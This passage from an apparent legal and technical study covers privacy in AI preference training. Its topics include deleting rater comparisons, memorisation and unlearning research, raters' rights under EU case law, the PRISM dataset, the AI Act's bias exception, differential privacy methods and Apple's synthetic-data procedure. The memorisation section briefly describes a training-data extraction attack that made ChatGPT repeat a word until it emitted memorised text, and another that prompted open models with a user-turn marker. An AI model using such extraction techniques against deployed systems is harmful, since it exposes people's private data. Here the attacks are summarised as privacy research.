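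The preference pair, which consists of the prompt and the two answers, is stored in a separate dataset. The developer can delete the pair if it kept a code linking the pair to the chat. Without the code, the developer would have to search for the text, and an exact search would fail if it had replaced Marc's name and changed the sum. The rater's choice is of little use without the answers, so the developer would normally delete that too.

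The reward model contains no row for this comparison. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ in small steps, and one comparison pushes them in the direction

$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

where $\nabla_\theta\,\Delta$ is the direction that most quickly widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. If the model already gave the preferred answer a 95% chance of winning, the multiplier is 0.05. If it gave both answers an equal chance, the multiplier is 0.5. The size of the push therefore depends on everything the model had learned up to then, and each later push depends on this one. The developer cannot simply subtract the comparison afterwards.

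A developer can retrain the reward model without the pair, which removes the pair's influence completely and takes fairly little compute. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reduce that compute further. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. In one experiment, on shopping records, this made removal 4.63 times faster than full retraining. A developer could use the same design for a group of reward models that score answers jointly.

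Retraining the reward model does not change a chatbot already trained on its scores. The deleted comparison may have made that chatbot slightly more cautious about loans between friends, but this caution reveals nothing about the user or Marc. The data protection question is whether the chatbot can still produce their details.

### What preference-trained models remember

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that preference training had not erased text ChatGPT memorised earlier, even though the chatbot did not normally reproduce it. The researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. These passages came from the first stage of training, on public text, so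 the experiment does not show whether user conversations can be extracted.

In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (2024), Pappu, Porter and colleagues examined preference data by following examples through each stage of training a code-completion model. The model was much less likely to memorise data used for the reward model or for the final stage than data it had learned to imitate. But most of what it memorised during imitation stayed memorised afterwards. Training directly on preferences, with a method closely related to DPO, led to more copying than training with a reward model, so the choice of method affects privacy.

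More recent work suggests that prompts can leak too. In *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave publicly available models only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. The models then wrote prompts, many of which closely matched data from their later training stages. By a conservative estimate, searching for nearly identical wording would have undercounted the useful matches by a factor of ten. Even prompts from reinforcement learning became easier to extract, which is surprising because that stage rewards only the answers. The prompts in that test were problems with checkable solutions rather than private chats, so the risk for ordinary preference training may differ, but developers cannot assume that users' prompts won't leak.

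### Removing what a model has learned

Full retraining is the only method certain to remove a conversation's influence from a model, and it is too expensive to repeat for each deletion request. Researchers have therefore developed unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of selected data from a trained model. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods by training a model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then trying to remove what it had learned about some of them. None of the methods tested produced a model that behaved as if it had never been trained on those authors.

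*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) improves on earlier unlearning methods by borrowing from preference training. It treats the text to be forgotten as a rejected answer with no preferred answer, and uses that half of the DPO formula to make the text less likely. On the *TOFU* test, it gave reasonable results when removing half of the data, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

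Making a model less likely to produce text does not necessarily remove the information, however. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The treated models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored each parameter in four bits, a routine way to save memory, because the changes from unlearning were so small that rounding undid most of them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained treated models on some of the removed facts, which restored 88% of the original accuracy on other removed facts.

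These figures describe the methods and models of 2024, but they still give regulators a reason to ask how a developer tested its claim to have removed someone's data. A test that only asks the chatbot about Marc would miss information that reappears after compression or further training. If the chatbot is available only through a website, the developer can also block answers that mention Marc's debt. This protects Marc in practice, but the information may remain in the model, and the filter needs a record of what to block.

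The most practical approach is to delete the conversation from the datasets immediately and train the next model without it. The old model keeps whatever it learned from the conversation until the developer retires it. New models appear every few months, so the developer may retire the old one well before five years have passed. But if the developer trains the new model on answers written by the old one, the new model can learn a memorised detail from those answers even after the conversation has been deleted.

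## Raters: judgments as personal data

When a developer deletes a preference pair, the rater's choice is normally deleted with it. The rater also has data protection rights, because a record of which answer someone preferred can be personal data about that person. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, one about an accountancy exam and the other about a failed Spanish bank, explain why.

### An exam script and a bank's shareholders

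Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book exam four times. In 2010 he asked the institute that ran the exam for all the data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner said that exam scripts are not generally personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017).

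The court held that personal data include opinions and assessments as well as facts, if they relate to the person. Information relates to someone if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's answers met all three criteria because they showed what he knew and how he reasoned, the institute had collected them to assess him, and the result could affect his career. The examiner's comments related to Nowak for the same reasons. They also related to the examiner, since the same information can relate to several people. It made no difference whether the examiner knew whose script it was, because the institute could match the candidate's number to his name.

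The second case began after Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. According to Burton's *Rethinking Personal Data*, the SRB received more than 23,000 comments, gave each a code, and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte without the key to the codes. Some people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision.

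In September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that a personal opinion expresses a person's thinking and so necessarily relates to that person, without any need to examine its content, purpose or effect. The court also held that pseudonymised data may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify who wrote them.

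The case was about the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Burton notes that the court interprets the relevant terms the same way under the GDPR.

### A critique, a score and a click

A written critique is the easiest kind of rating to classify. If a rater writes that an answer about fasting was condescending to believers, the comment expresses the rater's thinking, just as the shareholders' comments expressed theirs, so it is personal data for anyone who can identify the rater. It may also reveal facts about the rater, for instance if they add that they fast.

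A labelling company can calculate a rater's accuracy score by including test questions with known answers or by comparing the rater's choices with those of colleagues. The score is like an exam mark because it describes the rater's work, the company produces it to assess the rater, and a rater with a low score can lose future tasks. But "accuracy" is a questionable word for judgments such as whether a reply about euthanasia is balanced, where a score of 70% means only that the rater agreed with other people 70% of the time. InstructGPT's raters often disagreed with one another, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a rater was careless.

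A bare choice between two answers is less clearly personal data. The rater's closest parallel in *Nowak* is the examiner, who also marks someone else's answers. The court accepted in passing that an examiner's comments relate to the examiner, but it did not discuss examiners' rights. It also contrasted an exam with a representative survey, which seeks information independent of the individual. Preference training resembles a survey in this respect, because the developer wants to know which answer people prefer, not what a particular rater thinks.

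*EDPS v SRB* weakens the survey argument, because an opinion now relates to its author regardless of why it was collected. A click expresses an opinion if the developer asks which of two answers about abortion the rater prefers. If the instructions are to choose the answer with fewer factual errors, the rater is applying the developer's rule. Even then, the click becomes information about the rater if the company uses it to score the rater. A developer would be wise to treat every choice as personal data while it is linked to a worker number.

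One choice reveals little about a rater, but many together can reveal a lot. Suppose, purely for illustration, that religious raters prefer the more traditional of two answers 60% of the time and other raters 40% of the time. Each traditional choice then multiplies the odds that a rater is religious by 1.5, and each of the other choices divides them by 1.5. If a rater makes 14 traditional choices out of 20, the odds rise by a factor of

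$$1.5^{14-6} = 1.5^{8} \approx 26$$

The probability that the rater is religious has now risen from 50% to about 96%. This assumes that the choices are independent. Real choices are not, so the true figure would be lower, and random errors in the labels would lower it further. But the example shows how a developer could end up with special category data without asking about religion. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that information can be special category data even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly.

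A developer may argue that it does not know who its raters are, because the labelling company keeps the names and sends only worker numbers. This reverses the situation in *EDPS v SRB*, where the controller held the key linking codes to people and the outside recipient, Deloitte, did not. Here the developer's own processor usually holds the key. If the developer can require its processor to hand over the names, it can hardly claim to have no means of identifying the raters. Burton points out that the court left open whether its conclusion about Deloitte would have been the same if Deloitte had been a processor.

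### Workers who cannot easily refuse

Consent is a poor legal basis for most data about raters, because someone who depends on a labelling platform for income may not feel free to refuse. A rater could also withdraw consent at any time, and the developer would then lose labels it had paid for.

A contract is a better basis for recording the ratings, because a company cannot check or pay for the work without a record of it. The developer can rely on legitimate interest to train on the ratings, since people hired to rate chatbot answers expect this. They may not expect the developer to publish their critiques or use their scores to predict who will quit, so it would have to justify those uses separately.

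Neither basis is enough for questions about a rater's ethnicity, religion or politics. The company will usually need explicit consent to collect the answers, and raters can give it freely only if they can skip the questions without losing pay or future work. A labelling company that promises this could make the promise more credible by hiding the answers from the staff who assign tasks.

### Who is responsible for what

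CNIL's *Annotating data* (2026) is the most detailed guidance from a European regulator on labelling data for AI. It covers the people whose data annotators label, such as patients whose blood results a doctor has marked with a diagnosis. CNIL has not extended it to the annotators themselves, but its account of each party's role is still useful.

If a company builds a dataset to a customer's order, CNIL treats the company as the customer's processor. A company that sells a ready-made dataset has to design it so that customers can comply with data minimisation, for example by letting them take some categories of annotation without others.

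| Activity | Likely controller | What this means for raters |
|---|---|---|
| Rating answers to a developer's order | The developer | The labelling company follows its instructions and helps it answer raters' requests |
| Hiring, paying and assigning tasks | The labelling company | Raters take questions about these records to the labelling company |
| Scoring raters | The developer for checks on its own project; the labelling company if it reuses scores for other clients | Raters may have to ask both |
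| Selling a ready-made dataset | The labelling company, then each buyer for its own use | Buyers have their own duties if they can identify raters |

Raters also have duties. For example, if one of the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations copied a chat for private purposes, they would become responsible for it.

Some of CNIL's recommendations would create more data about raters. It recommends that companies measure how often annotators agree, log changes, check random samples of their work and let them comment on the instructions. It also recommends telling the people whose data is labelled about the annotators' pay, working conditions and psychological support, so a chatbot user could learn something about the person who read their conversation.

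A developer established in Ireland also has these duties towards raters in Kenya, because the GDPR covers processing in the context of an EU establishment's activities, wherever the people concerned live.

### A rater's request for their own data

If the contractor who rated the French user's question about her illness and Marc's debt asks for a copy of their own data, they should receive their choices, critiques and scores, and any supervisor's remarks about their work. They may not be entitled to the conversation, because the court held that Nowak's right of access did not extend to the exam questions, and the conversation also contains private details about two other people. But a list of 4,000 choices between "first answer" and "second answer" would mean almost nothing to the contractor, so the company could add a short description of each task without revealing who the user was.

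The contractor could not use the right to rectification to change a choice they now regret. The court said Nowak could not use it to correct his wrong exam answers, because they accurately showed what he knew at the time. But it accepted that a record would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed up two candidates' scripts. A rater could likewise demand a correction if the company had calculated their score from someone else's work.

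Portability, the right to receive data in a form that another company can use, works differently for raters and users. CNIL explains that the right covers an annotation only if the person requesting it provided it and the legal basis is consent or a contract. The rater provides the ratings, not the user, so a rater working under a contract could ask for them in a reusable format. The right does not cover the rater's quality score, because the company calculated it, although a rater who wants to move to another platform would probably find the score more useful than the ratings.

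The court also recognised that candidates have an interest in objecting if an exam body publishes their answers or sends them to third parties without permission. A rater could object to publication for reasons relating to their own situation, for instance if their critiques of political answers would put them at risk at home. They would find it harder to justify objecting to ordinary training, since the company hired them to provide feedback for it.

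The court considered it unnecessary to keep an exam script in identifiable form once nobody can challenge the result. A labelling company could similarly delete the link between names and ratings once it has paid the raters and the time for disputes has passed. The developer still has a reason to keep a number for each rater, because it may want to remove all the labels from someone it finds was clicking at random. Giving each rater a new random number for every project would allow this without building a profile of them over several years.

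### What PRISM recorded and published

A dataset reveals much more about raters when it links their ratings to their personal characteristics. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to study how preferences differ between people. They used the research platform Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour. In late 2023 the participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They scored up to four answers to each opening prompt from 1 to 100, continued with the model they had scored highest, and then commented on the whole conversation.

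A survey recorded the participants' age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, marital status, employment status, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. Each question had a "prefer not to say" option. None of these questions covered politics, but participants also described their values in their own words, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss controversial subjects. Many chose abortion, elections or the Israel–Palestine conflict, so the conversations contain political opinions.

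Participants had to read a consent form and tick a box before they started. In the form, the researchers said they would store the data under a numeric ID, release them publicly and possibly transfer them outside Europe. They promised not to collect names, contact details or IP addresses, but acknowledged that demographic information and self-written answers could identify someone. Participants therefore learned who would receive their data before they provided any, as *EDPS v SRB* requires.

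The form gave participants only 14 days after submission to withdraw their data. The University of Oxford, which led the collection, is subject to the UK GDPR, under which people can withdraw consent at any time. The 14-day limit would therefore be a problem if consent were the legal basis, but a public university can often rely on its public task instead and use a consent form for ethical reasons. Kirk and colleagues set no such deadline in the terms of the published dataset, where they promise to remove a person's entries within 30 days of verifying their identity.

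The published files contain the survey answers, the conversations and every scored answer, all linked by participant ID. The survey is in a separate file, so a developer that needs only the ratings can leave the profiles out, which fits CNIL's advice on ready-made datasets. But anyone can use the IDs to combine the files.

Software searched the texts for phone numbers and email addresses and flagged 167 passages written by participants. The researchers read all 167 and found no identifying information. This check could not detect people identifiable from a combination of characteristics. The British and American samples accounted for at least 600 participants, so the other 36 countries of residence had on average no more than 25 each. Splitting 25 people by gender and five age groups leaves an average of two or three per group, even before considering religion or marital status. The files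 also include participants' original descriptions of themselves, with 264 different wordings for ethnicity and 137 for religion, and an unusual wording could identify someone.

The only person in a dataset with certain characteristics may be identifiable to some people but not others. A colleague who knows that someone took part might recognise them and read their views on religion or a workplace dispute, while a stranger may have no way of finding a name. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the same file could be personal data for the colleague's employer but not for the stranger. The terms forbid attempts to identify participants, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk remains.

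Erasure is difficult once a dataset is public. The researchers can remove a participant from their own files, but not from copies others have downloaded or models they have trained. The GDPR requires a controller that has made data public to take reasonable steps to inform others using the data of an erasure request. Because anyone can download PRISM, the researchers may not know whom to inform. Kirk and colleagues have also said they will not update the dataset, so users have little reason to check for a new version. Mandatory registration would partly solve this problem, but it would make the data less open.

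Community Alignment, a larger dataset that researchers at Meta released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries, including France and Italy. Its published fields include the raters' political leaning, which PRISM's survey did not ask about. Many of its raters judged the same prompts, whereas PRISM's participants mostly wrote their own. Shared prompts make it easier to compare groups fairly, but they also mean that each rater has in effect completed a questionnaire about their values, and others can compare their answers with those of fellow raters.

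### Finding out whose values a model reflects

Kirk and colleagues' results show why researchers want such data. The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven places among those from Africa. In the United States, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared alongside others.

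They also simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the population was slightly higher than when a representative sample of 100 people did, but non-white people were worse off. A developer that had not recorded ethnicity would have seen the higher average but not the harm to non-white people.

This is a strong argument for collecting special category data, but it does not show that every preference dataset needs them. A developer could first group raters by their choices alone, without asking about ethnicity or religion, to see whether a sizeable minority consistently dislikes the answers that the majority prefers. The choices would not reveal whether that minority consists mainly of Muslims, for example, which the developer would need to know to tell discrimination from a difference in taste. It could then ask a smaller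 panel of volunteers about their religion instead of recording it for every rater.

CNIL recommends replacing special category data with other data, such as synthetic data, as far as possible. Synthetic data is less useful here, because a model asked to imitate Muslim raters may reproduce the assumptions the developer wants to test.

### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

The European Parliament and Council have made some of this research easier with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and is separate from the GDPR changes still under negotiation.

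The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special category data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, so it now covers the developer of an ordinary chatbot. The regulation treats preventing harmful bias as a substantial public interest, which is one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. The developer still needs an ordinary legal basis.

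The conditions are strict. The table shows how the main ones apply to preference data. The conditions are as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Condition | A developer's internal test | A public dataset such as PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| The user of the data provides or deploys AI | Met | Not met by a university that only publishes data |
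| The bias could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination | Depends on the test | Too narrow for a general study of preferences |
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Often arguable | Arguable |
| No other party receives or accesses the special category data | Possible | Not met |
| The data are deleted once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | Possible | Hard to meet once others have copies |

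The exception therefore does not cover the publication of datasets like PRISM, whose creators have to rely on explicit consent or the GDPR's rules for research. It could cover a developer that privately checks whether its reward model gives lower scores to answers that Black or Muslim raters prefer, but only if the difference matters. The bias clearly falls within Article 4a if the chatbot gives Muslims worse advice about their legal rights, but probably not if they merely like its jokes less. The article also mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs, a description that fits a chatbot trained on users' reactions to its answers.

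Labelling companies usually recruit the raters, so on a strict reading of the ban on access by other parties, they could not collect information about raters' religion and pass it to the developer. A processor that acts only for the developer may not count as another party, but the article does not settle this. The developer could avoid the problem by collecting this information directly from raters through its own form.

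A developer may also be unable to use the exception to test an unreleased chatbot, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market. Under the regulation's preamble, however, providers of high-risk systems should be able to correct bias while they prepare to comply, which suggests that they can use the exception before release. A developer can more safely rely on Article 4a to test a chatbot that is already on the market.

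Mondaq reports that the EDPB and the EDPS wanted the exception to apply only where the risk from bias was sufficiently serious. The final text lists the kinds of harm that count but does not set that threshold. The exception still covers only the detection and correction of bias, so a developer that wanted to store raters' religion to give each religious group the answers it likes best would need the raters' explicit consent.

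## Differential privacy: protecting people inside preference data

A developer that replaces raters' names with random numbers still has their choices, and a long list of choices can suggest a rater's religion or politics. Differential privacy addresses this by adding randomness when the developer collects the data or trains on them. The outcome should then be roughly the same whether or not the dataset includes a particular person (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data*).

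### What the formula promises

Let $M$ be a procedure that involves some chance, such as training a reward model with added noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number $\delta$ allows for a rare failure, and experiments often set it to 0.00001.

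When $\delta$ is zero, the formula limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose the attacker knows everything in the dataset except which of two answers a rater preferred, and considers both equally likely. Seeing the trained model can multiply the attacker's odds on either answer by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The attacker can therefore become at most 62% sure of the rater's choice at $\varepsilon=0.5$, 73% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 95% at $\varepsilon=3$. At $\varepsilon=8$ the limit is 99.97%, which rules out almost nothing. Real attacks usually fall far short of these limits, but the formula does not guarantee this.

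Privacy budgets add up, so a developer that uses the same data twice at $\varepsilon=1$ reaches a total of 2. But once a result is differentially private, the developer can process it further without adding to that total, as long as it does not go back to the original data.

### One choice, one exchange or one person

The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. In the earlier example, a French user told a chatbot about her multiple sclerosis and her friend Marc's debt, and a contractor chose between two answers.

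| What counts as one record | Whom it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The choice in one comparison | The contractor, for that choice | The illness, the debt and any pattern in the contractor's other choices |
| A prompt, its two answers and the choice | The user, Marc and the contractor, for that exchange | Facts and patterns that recur across exchanges |
| All of one rater's choices | The contractor | The illness and the debt |
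| Everything one user contributed | The user, and Marc as far as she wrote about him | What other users wrote about Marc |

If the same person appears in ten records, a guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ per record weakens to $\varepsilon=10$ for that person, so including their data could change the probability of any given output by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Much of the research protects only raters' choices, because it treats the prompts as public. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset in which raters compared summaries of public Reddit posts. Treating prompts as public is reasonable for Reddit posts but not for private conversations with a chatbot.

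### Flipping some of the choices

The simplest method is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. The rater's software reports the true choice with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise reports the opposite. At $\varepsilon=1$ it keeps about 73% of choices and flips 27%. Since $p/(1-p)=e^{\varepsilon}$, this meets the definition exactly, with $\delta=0$. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is true, so the rater can always deny it.

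The developer knows how often the software flips a choice and can correct for it. If a share $q$ of raters really prefer answer A, the expected share of reports for A is

$$\tilde q = pq+(1-p)(1-q)=(1-p)+(2p-1)\,q$$

and the developer can solve this for $q$:

$$\hat q=\frac{\tilde q-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

At $\varepsilon=1$, for example, if 60% of raters prefer A, about 55% of reports will favor A, and the correction turns that 55% back into 60%.

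Training a reward model needs a similar correction, which Chowdhury and colleagues build into the loss. Let $\tilde\Delta$ be the reward of the answer reported as preferred minus the reward of the other. Instead of the usual $-\log\sigma(\tilde\Delta)$, the developer minimises

$$-p\log\sigma(\tilde\Delta)+(1-p)\log\sigma(-\tilde\Delta)$$

If $\Delta$ is the same difference for the rater's true choice, then $\tilde\Delta$ equals $\Delta$ with probability $p$ and $-\Delta$ otherwise. On average, the terms in $\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ cancel and leave $-(2p-1)\log\sigma(\Delta)$. This is the ordinary loss multiplied by a constant, so the noisy choices train the reward model in the same direction, on average, as the true choices would.

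The correction does not remove the random error. Dividing by $2p-1$ magnifies the error in $\hat q$, and halving an error takes four times as many labels. When opinion is evenly split, the developer therefore needs more labels by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}=\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)^2$$

At $\varepsilon=1$ this factor is about 4.7, so a developer that needed 33,000 comparisons without noise would need about 155,000 with it. The square root of the factor also appears in the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for a simple reward model. The calculation assumes that the choices are independent and that the software flips each one separately. The figure of 4.7 applies when raters are evenly split, which is the most favourable case. If 90% prefer the same answer, the factor is about 11.

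The number of comparisons needed rises steeply when one person gives many labels. To protect ten labels under a total privacy budget of 1, the developer can give each a budget of 0.1. The software then keeps only 52.5% of the choices, barely more than a coin toss would, and the developer would need about 400 times as many comparisons, or about 13 million instead of 33,000. Ten such labels together carry about a fortieth as much information as one ordinary label. A single label with the whole budget carries about a fifth as much, so the developer would learn more by asking each person only once.

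The problem is worse with professional raters, because each one labels many prompts. About 40 people covered the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison dataset, or some 800 each if they shared the work equally. With one label per prompt and a total privacy budget of 1 per rater, the factor would be about 2.6 million. Randomised response is therefore much better suited to occasional thumbs-up clicks from millions of users than to a small paid workforce.

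Chowdhury and colleagues also analyse a central version, in which the developer collects raters' true choices and adds noise once, during training. They find that the extra error from privacy shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of labels, rather than to its square root. However, raters have to trust the developer with their true choices.

Jiang and colleagues argue that flipping labels biases training with DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on comparisons. They observe that swapping the preferred and rejected answers changes a training step only along one direction, and that the direction depends on the text, not on the choice. Their method, PrivDPO, therefore adds randomness only along that direction, by multiplying the loss for each comparison by a random factor. They tested it on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and report no notable loss of quality. PrivDPO protects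 each choice separately, so the problem described above remains for a rater who makes hundreds of choices.

### Protecting all of a rater's choices

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes AUP-RLHF, a method that protects all of a rater's choices. It builds on DP-SGD, the standard way of training a model with differential privacy. DP-SGD calculates how each record would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed limit, and adds noise in proportion to that limit.

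For each rater, AUP-RLHF averages the changes from all their labels. It then checks whether most raters' averages lie close together, and stops training if they do not. Otherwise it discards outliers, averages the rest and adds noise. An average over 50 labels varies less between people than a single label does, so each rater can shift the result less and the method needs less noise. In theory, the method's error falls as each rater contributes more labels, whereas the error of randomised response rises.

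Zhang and colleagues tested the method with reward models on two tasks, writing film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. For the summaries, they used 1,800 raters with 50 labels each and had GPT-4 compare the output with the same model's summaries from before preference training. AUP-RLHF did better than the other private methods, but at $\varepsilon=3$ its summaries won only 39% of the comparisons on a 2-billion-parameter model, so the developer would have done better to skip preference training. At $\varepsilon=8$ they won 63%, but the formal protection at that level is very weak.

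The advantage over ordinary DP-SGD also depends on the privacy budget. With 50 labels per rater, the effective noise at $\varepsilon=3$ was 0.46, compared with 1.18 for a version of DP-SGD that protects whole users. At $\varepsilon=1$ the two were almost equal, at 2.43 and 2.40. Because Zhang and colleagues treat the prompts as public, the method would not hide the French user's illness even with a very small budget.

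### Protecting the prompt as well

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a method that protects the prompt, both answers and the choice together. The method adds noise only when training the reward model and never uses the private data to change the chatbot. A public chatbot writes several candidate answers, and the reward model picks the best. Because this step relies only on the finished reward model, it uses up no more of the privacy budget.

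Cho and Sun apply DP-SGD to the reward model because noise does less damage there. When a chatbot assigns an answer a very low probability, training on that answer can require a very large change to the model. DP-SGD has to shrink such changes, which distorts the training. Cho and Sun freeze a public 2-billion-parameter model and train only a small scoring layer with 2,049 parameters on top. The changes to this layer have a known upper limit, so DP-SGD seldom needs to shrink them.

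They trained on 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations that Anthropic collected, and tested on another 8,000.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private reward model and private chatbot training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

The figures measure how often each method scored the preferred answer higher, and guessing would achieve 50%. The comparison is not quite even because the reward model scores answers explicitly, while the other two methods were judged by how probable they made each answer. Cho and Sun give no result without privacy for this test, so the loss of quality from adding privacy is unknown. Quadrupling the privacy budget added less than one percentage point, which suggests that the tiny scoring layer limits accuracy more than the noise does. A larger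 reward model might do better, but it would also be harder to train privately.

Choosing among ready-made answers has its own limits. In one example, a user asked for a businessman's phone number. The system picked an answer with an invented number when it had two or four candidates, but a refusal when it had eight or more. Protecting privacy this way therefore takes more computing, because the chatbot has to write many answers for each one it shows. The guarantee also covers one exchange at a time, so someone who contributes dozens of conversations gets much weaker protection.

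A different approach produces a private dataset that a developer can reuse. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) group similar preferences, train a private reward model for each group, and use these models to rank new answers to public prompts. At $\varepsilon=2$, a model trained on the resulting dataset won 56.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, while one trained on the real data won 37.0%. The new answers were probably better than those in the original dataset, since privacy noise cannot explain an improvement.

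However, their method discards groups with too few examples, because one person's data could influence a small group's model too much. The PRISM study found that a model chosen by white Americans left non-white people less satisfied. Dropping small groups could hide this kind of disagreement, so a developer may have to choose between protecting minorities' privacy and learning what they prefer.

### How Apple chooses synthetic emails

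Apple uses differential privacy to make synthetic data more realistic. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) explains that the company needed user data to improve its writing tools but did not want to collect it from individuals. Invented emails are an alternative, but Apple would not know whether they resemble the emails people actually receive. Apple describes the following procedure:

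1. A language model writes a large set of emails on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, without seeing any real ones.
2. Apple converts each email into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as its topic, language and length.
3. It sends these embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have opted in to Device Analytics.
4. Each device computes embeddings for a few of the owner's recent emails and finds the closest synthetic one.
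5. The device reports its choice with some noise added, and without an IP address or an ID that Apple could link to an account.
6. Apple counts the reports and learns which synthetic emails the devices chose most often.
7. It uses these emails for training or testing, or creates variations, for instance by replacing tennis with football, and starts another round.

The real emails never leave the device. Apple uses a similar method to find popular prompts for Genmoji, its custom emoji, and says that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. This protects people with unusual requests, but also means Apple learns little about them. Similarly, an email about a rare disease is unlikely to influence the synthetic data much.

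Apple does not state the value of $\varepsilon$, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the guarantee is. Users may also opt in without being fully informed. Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy* begins with hardware, performance statistics and how people use their apps, so someone who skims it may not expect their phone to compare their emails with synthetic ones. The people who wrote those emails have no say, although the noise protects them too.

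The procedure can also be slow. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) describes a related method that sends thousands of candidates to every participating device each round and can take hours over tens of rounds. A research variant, *POPri* (2025), treats the devices' feedback as preference data and trains a language model to write more realistic synthetic text. It closed 68% of the accuracy gap between fully private and non-private training, compared with 52% for earlier synthetic data methods. Apple does not appear to have announced a successor to its 2025 procedure, and the papers Apple (2026) lists from its privacy workshop do not include one.

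Apple's procedure improves email summaries and writing tools, but it is not preference training, because the devices report which synthetic email looks most like a real one rather than which answer the owner prefers. A chatbot developer could adapt it to find realistic prompts, then pay raters to choose between answers to those prompts. The raters would never see a real conversation, but their own choices would still need protection.

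### Does the guarantee make a model anonymous?

Differential privacy can help a developer meet the EDPB's test of whether a model is anonymous, because it limits the extraction of personal data even by attacks not yet invented. Turkey's regulator, which wants objective, technical criteria for claims of anonymity, might also welcome a stated $\varepsilon$. But the EDPB's test sets no threshold for $\varepsilon$, and a regulator would also need to know what the developer counted as a record. If the guarantee covers only raters' choices, the reward model could still reveal something about users' prompts.

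The case for anonymity would be strongest for a reward model that outputs only a score and was trained with a small privacy budget covering everything each user contributed. Even that model is usually built on a language model trained on public text without differential privacy. If that text included a news report about Marc, adding noise during preference training would not remove anything the language model had learned from it. The chatbot needs its own assessment for the same reason.

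Differential privacy also does not prevent a developer from learning general patterns and applying them to individuals. A model trained with differential privacy can still learn that religious raters tend to prefer certain answers. Someone who obtains a particular rater's choices from another source could then use that pattern to guess the rater's religion.

### Which duties remain

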